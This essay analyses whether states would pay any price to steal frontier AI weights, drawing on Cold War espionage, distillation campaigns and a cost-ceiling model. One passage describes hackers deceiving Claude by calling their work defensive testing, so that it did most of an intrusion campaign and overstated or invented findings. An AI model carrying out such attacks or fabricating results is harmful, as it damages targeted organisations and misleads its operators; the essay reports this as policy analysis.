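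Much of the appeal of copying IBM's System/360 was its software. Engineers had to work out how to build the hardware with Soviet parts, but IBM's programs would run with small changes on any machine that used the same instructions. Production began around 1972, eight years after IBM announced the System/360. IBM had announced the successor, the System/370, in 1970, and the Soviet series later copied that too.

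The decision also limited later Soviet designs. Once factories and ministries had programs that needed IBM's instructions, the next Soviet computer had to support those instructions too, and its designers could start only after IBM had shown its new machine. A country in that position can get closer to the leader but has little chance of passing it.

It is harder to say how much of the Soviet lag came from copying. A Soviet computer of original design would still have needed chips from factories that were well behind American ones. Lebedev's institute kept designing its own machines, mainly for the military, and these didn't put the Soviet Union ahead either. Copying probably committed the Soviet Union to following IBM in general-purpose computers, while weak manufacturing did more to determine how far behind it was.

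### What the Stasi's spies were worth

East Germany offers the best measurements, because a database from the foreign intelligence service of its Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Between 1968 and 1989, the service's staff logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants and tagged each piece with keywords. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the keywords to match 151,627 of these pieces to 16 industries.

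They then measured each industry's *total factor productivity* in both Germanies, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. They estimated how the gap changed over the three years after information arrived:

change in gap = β × (items received / industry output) + effects of patents, the starting gap, the industry and the year

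A negative β means that stolen information narrowed the gap. The main estimate was −0.049, with a standard error of 0.013. When an industry received one standard deviation more information than usual, its gap shrank by 0.069, or about 7%.

The Stasi may have sent more spies into industries that it expected to fall behind, which would hide some of the benefit. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made another estimate using informants who stopped reporting, many of them probably because they had retired or lost their jobs, and found a larger effect, −0.121. They also tested whether the spying affected the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never received the stolen material, and found no consistent effect. The study covers only 16 industries, but these checks make it fairly convincing.

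Espionage helped most where East Germany was already close behind. The estimated effect (β) was −0.388 in the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gap and −0.032, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the quarter with the largest. Engineers who could nearly make a product themselves knew how to use a stolen design. The benefits also came mainly from a few items. Stasi evaluators gave the rating "very valuable" to under 3% of the items they graded. These items had by far the largest effect, while the two-thirds rated average had no effect that the study could detect.

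Without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War, according to Glitz and Meyersson's published paper (*American Economic Review*, 2020). If East German productivity was about 35% of the western level in 1989, as their working paper found, it would otherwise have been about 30%. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at roughly €10 billion a year. The foreign intelligence service's last chief said its annual operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. That budget probably leaves out much of the cost, but the return was still very large.

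Stealing was therefore far more cost-effective than building. But the working paper found that industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that espionage replaced some of East Germany's own research. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and said it wasn't a strategy for becoming a world leader.

Electronics is the industry most like AI, because its leaders were moving so quickly. About two-thirds of the classified items concerned computers and electronics. By 1970 East German engineers had reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. Yet West German productivity in the industry was 376% higher than East German in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have been 562% higher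 without espionage.

In November 1986 the East German optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, and agents delivered material on it in 1988. According to the historian Kristie Macrakis, industrial espionage reached its limits when East Germany turned to advanced computing. *Science and the Stasi* (Macrakis, 2009) argues that each smuggled document increased the dependence on spying and took effort away from real innovation. A science system built on copies, she says, can hardly lead in a field that changes as fast as computing.

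Espionage raised output but didn't produce a country that could lead. Macrakis calls the programme a failure and Glitz and Meyersson call it a success, but they disagree less than those verdicts suggest. According to Georgia Tech, Macrakis told *Science* that Glitz and Meyersson's study had basically quantified what she had already done qualitatively.

### Why stolen plans often aren't enough

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying weapons has become harder since the early Cold War. According to the paper, copying beats inventing only if the copier can acquire the necessary industrial skills fairly easily and the inventor's know-how also spreads fairly easily. Both conditions held around 1900. Imperial Germany soon built battleships to rival Britain's, and Japan went from mostly buying British warships in 1905 to building faster and heavier ones by 1913.

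Since then, complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three hundred components form about 45,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, while 300,000 form about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that matter. Much of what they learn is never written down and is spread among thousands of people.

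Mauro Gilli says in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out production steps or contain instructions that a copier can't follow. A variation of a tenth of a millimetre in a jet engine can cause serious problems. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

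The most common objection to their article came from political scientists, who said a state that wants something enough will get it. Mauro Gilli replied that some production skills take a very long time to learn, however much a country wants them. China has since fitted its J-20 stealth fighter with its own engines, so the engine example is now dated. But that took decades, which is consistent with the Gillis' claim that copying is slow rather than impossible.

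### Are weights an exception?

The Gillis' argument applies well to stolen training methods, because a developer has to fit them into its own system and find out why they don't work at first. It applies poorly to stolen weights, because a copy of a model is exact and the thief has no parts to make or tolerances to meet. The thief has to run the model but doesn't have to understand how its developer trained it.

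Stealing weights is therefore more like stealing a jet that the thief can copy as often as it likes than like stealing the plans for one. It also differs from the other Cold War thefts. Fuchs gave Moscow the design of a bomb, but building the bomb still took years, and a smuggled memory chip didn't come with the factory needed to make more.

The nearest precedent is the Soviet Union's copying of IBM software. The Soviet Union could run the programs without knowing how to write them, so it immediately benefited from years of American work, but it then needed IBM's next version too. A state that steals weights would be in a similar position when the developer releases a better model. It would be less tied to one developer than the Soviet Union was to IBM, because a ministry can switch language models much more easily than it can rewrite all its programs for a different computer.

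Stolen know-how helped East German industries most when they were near the technological frontier, which supports the view that stolen methods are most useful to a country with strong developers. A country without strong developers would gain more from a finished model than from methods.

This exception applies to using a stolen model. A state that wants to build the next model still has the problems the Gillis describe, unless the stolen one can do enough AI research to solve them. No Cold War theft provides a precedent for that, because no stolen bomb or computer could design its successor.

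### The public record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Reuters reported few known cases in its coverage of letters that Representative Ro Khanna sent to AI companies on 30 September 2026. That looser wording might include leaks such as that of Meta's first Llama model. No confirmed theft of a frontier model by a state seems to have become public since. The Financial Times's account of OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences in December described weaknesses that a state could exploit.

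Some insiders think the public record is wrong. Mahmood's brief cites interviews by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which employees of American developers reportedly said that states regularly steal frontier weights. They also said researchers joke that their own company is the leading Chinese AI lab because China is probably spying on all of it. The employees may believe this without having seen any evidence of a theft. The brief also says that Linwei Ding worked with Chinese intelligence officers, but the trial judge's later ruling doesn't support that claim.

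There is better evidence that attackers are trying to get in. Mahmood notes that OpenAI has reported that a Chinese group, which it calls SweetSpecter, has since at least 2024 been sending OpenAI staff personalised emails designed to let hackers into the company. The group might have wanted weights, research or information about users.

The record of distillation is much larger. Anthropic alone has counted about 190 million exchanges. The American agencies have alleged distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China rejects such charges.

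Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects to how Washington describes distillation. Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, writes that developers use distillation widely, that its legal status is ambiguous, and that American firms have used similar methods on each other. In Xiao's view, the United States has turned a technical and commercial dispute into a matter of national security, and the resulting restrictions raise barriers for poorer countries as well as for China. Xiao doesn't address fake accounts or evasion of access limits, which are the strongest part of the American complaint. Xiao expects tighter controls to speed up China's efforts to develop its own technology, which would push it towards building its own models.

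### Do states prefer the cheaper route?

These records are not enough to conclude that states compared the routes and chose distillation because it is cheaper than theft.

A provider can count distillation requests because they all pass through its servers. The victim of a successful theft may never notice it, and a company or government that does may keep quiet. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and a 20% chance that such a theft would be public by now. The lack of a public case should lower their estimate only to 44%, which is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5). If the chance of publicity were 80%, the estimate should fall to 17%.

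Cold War espionage suggests that a theft is unlikely to become public. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test and more than five years after he began work at Los Alamos. The Stasi ran thousands of informants, and Glitz and Meyersson say West Germany exposed very few of those engaged in industrial espionage. Historians know the scale of the programme mainly because East Germany collapsed and the Stasi's database happened to survive. Weights may be harder to steal quietly because the files are so large, but a few years without a confirmed case is weak evidence that no state has stolen them.

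Another difficulty is that the distillers are companies. Alibaba can open accounts with an American provider, but breaking into that provider's servers would be far riskier for it, so its choice is weak evidence of what an intelligence service would do. If Beijing merely tolerates the campaigns, it gives up almost nothing by doing so.

The companies behind the distillation campaigns probably didn't have Claude's current weights. If Chinese intelligence had stolen the weights and passed them on, Alibaba could have generated better training data itself and would have had little reason to collect Claude's answers on such a scale. An intelligence service might still have the weights and use them only for its own hacking, since each company that received a copy would make discovery more likely.

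The lack of cases might also mean that states have tried and failed. This explanation is less persuasive if the leading companies' defences really are only at about SL3, but outsiders could not tell a state that had repeatedly failed from one that had never tried.

The Cold War cases also count against treating theft and the other routes as alternatives. The Soviet Union spied on the American bomb while building its own reactors, and East Germany kept a research programme alongside its spies. Theft was the cheap part in both countries, and the Soviet Union spent far more on reactors and factories than on spies, even though it badly wanted the bomb.

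The record mostly covers years when states had good substitutes for stolen weights. Now that Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for selected customers, an intelligence service that had no reason to steal a model in 2024 might have a reason today.

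## Do the cheaper routes show that a state would not pay any price?

A state can estimate the most it should pay for stolen weights from four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the theft succeeds.
- *f* is the share of the state's intended use that its chips can support.
- *v* is the value per month of having the stolen model instead of the next-best option.
- *L* is the number of months until the next-best option is as good.

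The most a state should spend on the attempt is then about *p* × *f* × *v* × *L*.

Suppose a theft has an even chance of success (*p* = 0.5), and the state has enough chips for half of what it wants to do with the model (*f* = 0.5). With enough chips, the model would be worth $2 billion a month more than the best alternative, which will catch up in four months. The ceiling on what the state would pay is 0.5 × 0.5 × $2 billion × 4, or $2 billion. RAND's limit for a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states is $1 billion, so the theft is worth attempting. The table keeps *p* and *f* at 0.5 and changes the other figures one at a time.

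| Case | Value per month (*v*) | Months (*L*) | Ceiling | Worth a $1 billion operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 billion | 4 | $2 billion | Yes |
| The alternative is nearly as good | $0.5 billion | 4 | $0.5 billion | No |
| The alternative takes a year to catch up | $2 billion | 12 | $6 billion | Yes |

These figures are only illustrative, and *v* would be very hard to measure for a real model. But since *p* and *f* can't exceed 1, the ceiling can't exceed *v* × *L*. A state would therefore pay "any price" only if a month with the model had unlimited value, or if the state would never get a comparable model any other way.

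Cheaper routes reduce both *v* and *L*. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation halves a 13-month gap. With the other figures as in the starting case, that would lower the ceiling from $6.5 billion to $3.25 billion. The value per month would probably fall too, because a state that is less far behind already has a better model. If that value also halved, the ceiling would be about $1.6 billion, a quarter of the original, and the theft would still be worth paying $1 billion for.

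The cheaper routes limit what a state would pay to steal model weights, but that limit may still be higher than the cost of a theft. Anthropic says distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. If that is right, a state has less to gain from stealing the weights of a model it can distil.

Gekker and colleagues take a stronger view of theft, warning that it could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is plausible for a state with no AI industry, but less so for China, whose best models have been about six months behind the frontier.

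Whether theft is worthwhile depends as much on the company's defences as on the alternatives. If the leading companies are at about SL3, an operation costing $10 million might succeed. Suppose it has only a 5% chance of success, the state can use half of the model's potential, and the alternative catches up in six months. The theft is then worthwhile if the model is worth at least $67 million a month more than the alternative. Under the same assumptions, a $1 billion operation with a 50% chance of success would require a difference of $667 million a month. Cheap alternatives therefore do little to protect a company with weak defences, but they could make a strongly defended model not worth stealing.

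### Using every route at once

A state can pursue theft and the other routes at the same time. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad, distilling American models and using those models in their own research. It also accuses Alibaba of using Claude for distillation and for work on reinforcement learning and model architecture, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

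This is a good reply to the claim that a state that can use distillation would have no use for stolen weights. But it doesn't change the ceiling, because *v* already measures what the stolen model would add after the state had used every other route.

Other routes can also make theft more attractive. If the state in the starting case bought enough chips to raise *f* from 0.5 to 0.75, its ceiling would rise from $2 billion to $3 billion. Better distillation would lower the ceiling, because it would improve the state's alternative to theft.

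Governments that try to slow a rival down can therefore make stolen weights more valuable to it. If American companies stopped all distillation, Chinese developers would fall further behind and the weights would become more valuable to Beijing. Limits on chip sales reduce what China could do with a stolen model, but they also lengthen the time it would need to match that model itself. If the limits halved *f* and doubled *L*, the ceiling would stay the same. Neither measure is necessarily a mistake, but both make it more important to protect the weights.

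Combining routes can also make a theft cheaper, because an employee who passes research secrets to a foreign service may have access to the servers that hold the weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025) assumes that about 0.5% of the roughly 1,000 people with sensitive access at the leading American company, or five people, were passing information to China in 2024. Dean chose the rate to match the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, so it is a guess based on history, not evidence about any AI company. If it is roughly right, China has already paid part of the cost of stealing the weights.

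### Models that companies don't sell

Distillation works only on models the distiller can query. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, instead of putting it on general sale. Anthropic says that with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An intelligence service could use the same capability to find flaws to exploit.

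Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has reported, targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). A model trained on Opus's answers might learn general reasoning that helps with hacking, but it can't copy what Mythos does better than Opus. Epoch AI expects that companies with less compute would struggle to keep up through distillation if the leading companies kept their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

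Restricted release may become more common. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the American government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. They add that an executive order of June 2026 set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. When a company holds back a model, a rival's next-best option is worse than it would otherwise be, and both *v* and *L* are higher.

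It is hard to say how much higher. Tests of Kimi K3 suggested that open models were far behind at the most serious kind of attack, but Epoch AI estimated in October that they lagged by only six to seven months on hacking. If withheld models are further ahead than that estimate suggests, the wait might be closer to a year, the case in which the ceiling is $6 billion.

A state can also hack with a rival's model by lying to it about the purpose of the work, without stealing the weights or training a model of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, who presented the work to Claude as defensive security testing and used the model against about 30 organisations. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses,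 collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

The operators probably paid far less for this than a theft would have cost, but they had to use Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic caught them. They also had to check Claude's work by hand because it overstated its findings and made some up. To use a restricted model, a group would probably have to take over an approved partner's account first, and the provider might notice that the partner's questions had changed. So an intelligence service that expects to use the model for years has much more reason to want the weights than one planning a single campaign.

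Holding a model back may also make it harder to steal. A company that serves a few dozen partners can keep the weights on fewer servers and give fewer employees access than one that serves millions of people. If so, restriction raises the value of a successful theft but lowers the chance of success. In the starting case, if a restricted model were worth three times as much to the state but the chance of stealing it were a third as high, the ceiling would still be $2 billion.

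### Models that speed up AI research

In the formula, the benefit of a theft ends when the alternative catches up. That is reasonable for a model that drafts documents or finds software flaws, but less so for one that does AI research, because the state keeps the methods the model discovers and can use them to build its next model.

Banerjee imagines a company whose internal use of a future "GPT-8" makes its AI research five times faster. He says a country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same factor, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake its rivals.

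Leapfrogging would be harder than this suggests, because the company still has the model. Suppose the company makes five months' worth of ordinary progress every month, while a rival without the model makes one. The rival steals the model but has fewer chips, so it reaches only half the company's pace. After four months, the company has made 20 months of progress and the rival has made 10, six more than it would have made without the theft. The rival is still falling behind, and to overtake the company it would need more chips or better people, or the company would have to slow down.

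*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of such a theft, reaches a similar result. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its *progress multiplier* measures how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI improves its methods as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power and covers only methods, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think account for about half of AI progress.

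In the scenario, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 speeds up the company's research by 50% in early 2026, and China could get nearly the same speedup by stealing it. China's intelligence services think they can do it, but "perhaps only once", because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so they wait. By January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, can triple the pace of research, and OpenBrain decides not to release it. China steals it in February, with help from an employee's access to the servers.

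OpenBrain detects the theft almost at once. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which mostly fail, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August, DeepCent has tested the stolen model, put it to work and trained it further, but it is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. OpenBrain has also built much better models since February. China is now two months behind, down from about six before the theft, but OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and China's is 10.

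Measuring the lag in months can be misleading here, because OpenBrain's multiplier had already reached 10 by June, so its two-month lead equals at least 20 months of ordinary progress in methods. China's lag in months shrank while the gap between the two countries' capabilities grew. The scenario supports both sides of the argument. China would have been even further behind without the theft, so the weights were clearly very valuable to it, but they didn't give it a lasting lead.

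The story is a forecast, and its numbers are guesses. AI Futures Project, which wrote it, says its uncertainty increases a great deal after 2026, and has since moved its estimate of when AI will be able to replace the best human programmers to a later date. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China steals Agent-2 while more than six months behind, but this scenario is from the same group and is not separate evidence.

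Some of the scenario's assumptions about security have held up well. In it, OpenBrain reaches SL3 during 2026, which is close to where the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic in December. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops and found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Their answers suggest that people in the field consider *p* fairly high, although they were not a random sample.

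### How much does AI speed up research today?

The value of stealing a research model depends on how large the multiplier is. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of cases, Claude either leads or does large parts of the work under close direction. Anthropic found no area where Claude works fully on its own.

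These figures measure how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster Anthropic makes progress. If tasks had to be done one after another, and Claude did its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI instead made 90% of the work four times faster, research would go 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 4), or 3.1, times as fast. Both calculations are consistent with Anthropic's figures, but they imply very different prices for the weights.

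The fourfold figure has some basis in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. gentic.news reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview. However, people often misjudge their own productivity, and producing four times as much code doesn't mean learning four times as much. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Chips also limit how quickly experiments can run.

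Outside researchers don't have enough information to settle the question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and that only evidence from inside the companies can. According to Mint, Anthropic bases its own measure on internal records such as Slack messages. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes both the extent of the automation and its effects as uncertain.

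In April Epoch AI guessed that the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. That still seems reasonable, although Anthropic's figures have risen quickly since. A model that made research 1.35 times as fast would give a thief about one extra month of progress every three months, if the thief had enough chips to use it fully. That is useful, but hardly enough to justify paying any price, especially as a rival can get some of the same help by paying to use a commercial model. Anthropic's claims about Alibaba suggest that Alibaba was already doing so.

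A company would have good reason not to sell a model that made research five times as fast, so states could find that the cheaper routes no longer offered a close substitute. But to use such a model, they would need enough chips to run thousands of agents and their experiments, which rules out nearly every state except China. Even China could use only part of the model's potential.

### Steal now or wait?

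If a state has only one chance to steal a model, the price it should pay today also depends on what it could steal later. Suppose today's model is the one in the starting case, with an even chance of success and a ceiling of $2 billion, and that next year's model will speed up research and keep its advantage for 12 months instead of four. If the chance of success stayed at 50%, waiting would triple the ceiling. If better security cut the chance to one in six, the two thefts would be worth the same, and at any lower chance the state should steal today's model.

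Dean thinks a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise a company's protection from the third level to the fifth. He defines the fifth level as a 95% chance of stopping the most capable states from stealing the weights within two months. If that left the state with a 5% chance, the ceiling for next year's model would be 0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion × 12, or $600 million, which is less than the top operation costs. A longer operation would have a better chance, so the state might pay more than this. But strong security could still make a very valuable model a poor target.

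This also makes the public record harder to interpret. A state that hasn't stolen a frontier model may not think one is worth what it would take to steal now, or may be saving its best chance for a better model.

### Could one month be worth any price?

Some people will object that these calculations don't matter if AI could give one country a decisive military advantage. A government that thought so might place unlimited value on a single month with the best model. That would make *v* infinite, and therefore the ceiling too, even if the theft had little chance of success.

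A government doesn't need to go that far to reach a very high price. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that having the model would prevent a defeat, and it would pay $10 trillion to prevent one. The model is then worth $100 billion to it, and with *p* and *f* at 0.5 the ceiling is $25 billion. No operation on RAND's scale costs close to that. But if the government thought the chance was 0.01%, the ceiling would be $250 million. The ceiling depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well, and a frightened enough government could persuade itself to pay almost anything.

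Even so, the belief wouldn't favour theft over everything else. A government that put no limit on the value of frontier AI would also want every chip and researcher it could get. Its budget and number of expert hackers are limited, so it would still have to consider what each billion dollars would add. At Chinese resale prices, $1 billion would buy roughly 30,000 smuggled chips with the power of an H100, which the state could use for every later model.

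China doesn't seem to put unlimited value on gaining a month. Beijing has turned down American chips it could have bought legally. It may have wanted to help Huawei or gain an advantage in trade talks, but a government that thought the next few months could decide everything would have taken the chips. That could change, and Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that Beijing is becoming more interested in artificial general intelligence.

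A stolen model is also one that the rival already has, so to gain a decisive advantage the thief would have to put it to use much faster or on a larger scale than the rival. Anthropic warns that China could do this, and might make up for a weaker model by adopting AI more quickly across its economy and security services. But if so, a state can get much of the advantage from a model that is a few months old, and the newest weights are worth less.

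Fear of a rival's advantage is a better reason to steal. A government that expected the United States to gain a decisive lead might pay a great deal to keep up, and free models would not reassure it if the best American models were a year ahead. I see no argument from the cheaper routes that would change its mind.

But if a month with the stolen model could decide a war, preventing the theft would be worth about as much to the United States as the theft would be to the attacker. Even if a state would pay any price to steal the model, a defence might still hold, because the United States might be willing to pay any price to protect it.

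### Three kinds of state

The marginal value of a stolen model varies greatly between states. The table gives an illustrative ceiling for each of several cases. The months in the North Korean case come from the measured gap between open models and the frontier, and the other figures are guesses.

| State and purpose | *p* | *f* | *v* per month | *L* in months | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
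| China, a model on general sale | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500 million | 6 | $750 million |
| China, a withheld model that speeds up research or hacking | 0.5 | 0.5 | $2 billion | 12 | $6 billion |
| North Korea, a model for hacking | 0.1 | 1 | $50 million | 6 | $30 million |
| A European ally, during a 19-day loss of access | 0.1 | 0.5 | $100 million | 0.6 | $3 million |

China, a rival with strong laboratories, has the most alternatives to stealing weights, but it would also gain the most from having them. It can distil models that are on sale, copy methods, hire researchers and train its own models that are about six months behind. With those alternatives, an ordinary model could be worth less to China than the cost of a top-priority theft. The case for stealing a withheld model is much stronger, because China has the chips to use it widely and the researchers to build on it.

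The ceiling leaves out what happens if China is caught. It might face sanctions, lose access to rented chips or suffer attacks on its own data centres, as it does in *AI 2027*. If Beijing put the expected damage at $3 billion, stealing the withheld model would still be worth up to $3 billion, but stealing the ordinary model would not be worth attempting at any price.

**A state with skilled spies and few chips.** North Korea has too few chips to use a stolen model to build better ones or run its whole government, but a hacking unit with 100 agents might need only a few dozen. Its *f* for hacking could therefore be close to 1. The table puts *v* at $50 million a month, about what analysts think the country spends on all its cyber operations. That generously assumes a stolen model would make those operations twice as productive as a free model would.

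Even so, the ceiling is only $30 million, which would justify a $10 million attempt on a company with weak defences but not a $1 billion operation. North Korea could also download an open model, or lie to a commercial one as the Chinese group did. As security improved, North Korea would probably lose its reason to steal weights long before China did.

Stolen research would be even less useful to such a state. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies regularly take algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these aren't very useful because Russia has no major AI project of its own. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails because it waited too long and put too little into getting spies into the right places. A finished model would have been much more useful to Russia than the secrets were.

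For an ally that depends on access to American models, theft would have made little sense as a response to losing Anthropic's best models in June 2026. A year-long operation can't help with a 19-day interruption, and if the ally were caught, it could lose the access it was trying to protect, along with American chips and intelligence. A longer interruption would raise the most it would be worth paying, but only until open models caught up. Six months at the same figures gives $30 million, which is little compared with what the ally would risk.

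An ally might still want the restricted hacking models for its own defence. Woodward and Rogoyski say Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, apart from certain trusted partners whom the government exempted on 26 June. They worry about countries whose enemies have frontier models while their own defenders do not. But they say basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so for now an ally would usually gain more from updating its software than from a better model.

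Such a government mainly needs control over the model it uses. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that national security agencies need weights they can inspect and run themselves, because otherwise a supplier could interrupt the service or change how the model behaves. A stolen model would solve part of that problem, but the government could hardly ask the developer for help with it. An open model gives the government the same control legally.

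Allies have faced a similar choice before. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, until 2000, and afterward kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the possibility of losing GPS was enough for Europe to build its own satellite system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Russia revived its system and China built one too, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The Europeans valued independence highly, and they paid for it by building satellites.
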